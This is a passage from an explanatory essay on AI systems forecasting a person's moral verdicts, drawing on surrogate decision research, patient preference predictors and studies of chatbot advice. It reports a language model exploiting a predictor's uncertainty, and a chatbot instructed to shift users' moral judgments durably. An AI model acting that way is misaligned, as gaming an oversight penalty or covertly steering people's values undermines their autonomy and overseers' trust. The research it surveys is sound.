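New situations make this worse, because that is where a sensible predictor should be least willing to rule anything out. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal predictor, more training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. They also trained a language model with this kind of penalty and found that it exploited the predictor's uncertainty, with bad but not catastrophic results. They acknowledge that the systems of the time were too weak to show the full failure. They propose using a predictor that asks for help when it is uncertain, but they could not test this because no practical version exists.

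In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that asks its mentor when a situation is unlike any it has met. They prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero, even if some mistakes are irreparable. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts where the agent started. Cohen and Hutter's long-run result instead compares the two from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent that had already done irreparable damage could still match a mentor who took over after the damage was done.

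The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones, but less reliably the less similar they are. For moral verdicts, someone has to define that similarity. For example, deleting a copied mind may involve the same command as deleting an old file. If the agent measures similarity by the command, it will treat the two cases as alike and won't ask before deleting the mind.

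The guarantee also weakens as situations differ in more ways. The bound on the total shortfall grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions along which situations vary. Ignoring constants, the bound over a million steps averages 0.03 per step if n is 1, but 0.53 if n is 10.

### Patients who cannot answer

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia. Under the standard of substituted judgment, a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to make the choice the patient would have made. Researchers test surrogates by giving hypothetical scenarios to people who can still answer and asking their relatives to predict the answers. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 such studies and found that surrogates were right about two-thirds of the time. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated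 Patients, and Why?* adds that the studies covered 19,526 pairs of answers and more than 90% of the 151 scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, reports a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

Even these figures can overstate how well relatives predict. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about hypothetical strokes. Surrogates predicted correctly 96% of the time whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have done slightly better.

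Discussing such decisions beforehand may not help much. One 1994 study in the dementia review linked earlier discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy, but *I Wish I Knew* cites other research suggesting that such discussions may not improve accuracy significantly.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that a statistical model could predict a patient's choice from surveys of similar people. Critics objected that a guess based on someone's age or religion does not respect them as an individual. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded by proposing to train a language model further on material from the patient's own life, such as emails, health records or interviews.

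*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first proof of concept, using a different kind of model and survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The model predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Its best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three versions were more accurate than the participants' partners. Always guessing the majority answer might come close to 70.6%, depending on how many participants wanted resuscitation.

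An early prototype at the National University of Singapore reached higher agreement with its participants, 86.7%, according to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*. The project also aims to help people think through their decisions, so some of the agreement could come from participants adopting the system's answers, if they saw those answers before giving their own.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) are encouraged by a study outside medicine. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had language models simulate them. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This figure is relative to people's own consistency, so if people repeated 80% of their answers, the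 simulations would match 68%.

Language models may also fail to use what they are told about a person. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, showing them 20 of a person's choices hardly improved their predictions of the rest, although a small neural network trained on the same 20 was right 82% of the time. The choices were therefore informative enough, and the problem was how the language models used them. Further training, as Earp and colleagues propose, might work better than examples in a prompt.

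Nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction is right, and a patient who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness. A researcher planning a similar system at Harborview, an American hospital, says in *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* that he can verify its predictions only with patients who survive. Earp and colleagues would therefore test their predictor on healthy people's answers to hypothetical scenarios, but had not completed such a test as of April 2026.

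A predictor could score well on that test and still miss its target. Earp and colleagues want to predict the choice that fits a patient's deeper values, even if panic or an irrational fear would lead the patient to choose differently. For example, they would not withhold an intravenous drug from an unconscious patient just because a fear of needles had always made the patient refuse. But healthy people's answers show what they would choose, fears included. An AI that predicts Ana's verdict has the same problem if its designers want her reflective verdict but test the AI against her quick answers.

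*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises another objection to the proposal. If the patient's records contain relevant evidence, a doctor or relative can read it directly. If they don't, a language model has no personal evidence to base a prediction on. This overlooks that, for familiar choices, many small clues can together support a forecast that no single email would. The objection is more persuasive for unprecedented dilemmas, since even a complete record of Ana's verdicts may contain nothing that separates the value she places on a mind from the value she places on an animal's body.

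People who have had to make these decisions also care about who makes them. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how the decision is made. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than the patient's likely choice.

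A prediction can also lead to a real decision if it comes early enough. Other ethicists have suggested that the predictor could draft a patient's instructions while the patient can still correct and approve them. An AI could likewise send Ana draft verdicts on cases she hasn't met yet, but she would then read its forecast before forming her own view.

### When the forecast changes the verdict

People's moral verdicts can move a long way towards an AI's advice. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued sometimes for and sometimes against (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They then showed each participant one of its answers before asking about Switch or Push. The advice influenced verdicts on both. In Push, 63% of people who read the argument for the sacrifice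 thought it right to push the man, compared with 25% of those who read the argument against.

Most participants did not notice the influence. Krügel and colleagues found that 80% believed they would have judged the same way without the advice, but the verdicts participants said they would have given still differed according to the advice they had read. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly recalled the advice and its source. People who ignored the advice may have been less likely to recall it, so the effect on a typical reader could be smaller.

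In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were what persuaded people. In a study of 1,269 people, they removed the arguments from some of the answers and left only the recommendation.

| Source of the advice on Push | Approve of pushing, advised to push | Approve of pushing, advised not to |
|---|---|---|
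| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% |
| "A moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "A moral advisor", recommendation only | 78% | 19% |

The argument made no statistically significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. Neither experiment had a group without advice, so the results show how far apart the two recommendations pushed people but not how far each moved them from the judgments they would have made on their own.

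*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) also found, in two studies with 1,925 people, that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions much as an expert's did. The advice had less effect on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. It might therefore sway Ana's verdict on Push less than her verdict on the copies, if the copies arouse little feeling in her.

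It is less clear how long the influence lasts. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and others with a neutral chatbot. Only the first chatbot changed their ratings, and the change was larger two weeks later. The sample was small, and the growth of the effect after the conversation needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, found that robot advisers shifted moral choices as much as human advisers did, but people often moved back towards their first preference after hearing different advice.

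None of these experiments showed participants a forecast of their own verdict. "You will probably approve" might influence Ana less than "you should approve", because it doesn't recommend anything, or more, because it appears to come from her own values. Suppose the forecast has the same effect as ChatGPT's bare recommendation on Push. An AI that chose its forecasts by tossing a coin would then be right 50% of the time if it kept them to itself and 77% of the time if it showed them to her, because 77% of people give the recommended verdict, whichever it is.

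A good record could make the problem worse. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, the share of dilemmas on which people preferred the AI's advice rose from 27% to 47% once they had evidence of its quality. If Ana's agreement with the forecasts convinces her that they are accurate, she may defer to them more, and her agreement will then be even weaker evidence of their accuracy.

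Designers can avoid this by recording each forecast where Ana can't see it and asking her before the AI acts. They would need to do this for a random sample of the decisions the AI would otherwise have made alone, including those it forecasts with high confidence, because asking only about doubtful cases would miss confident mistakes. If they asked 200 questions and Ana's answers matched about 86% of the forecasts, the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points. The sample would also need enough new cases to measure agreement on them separately. These are the hardest to find because the AI may have treated them as familiar, for example by classing the copies as old files.
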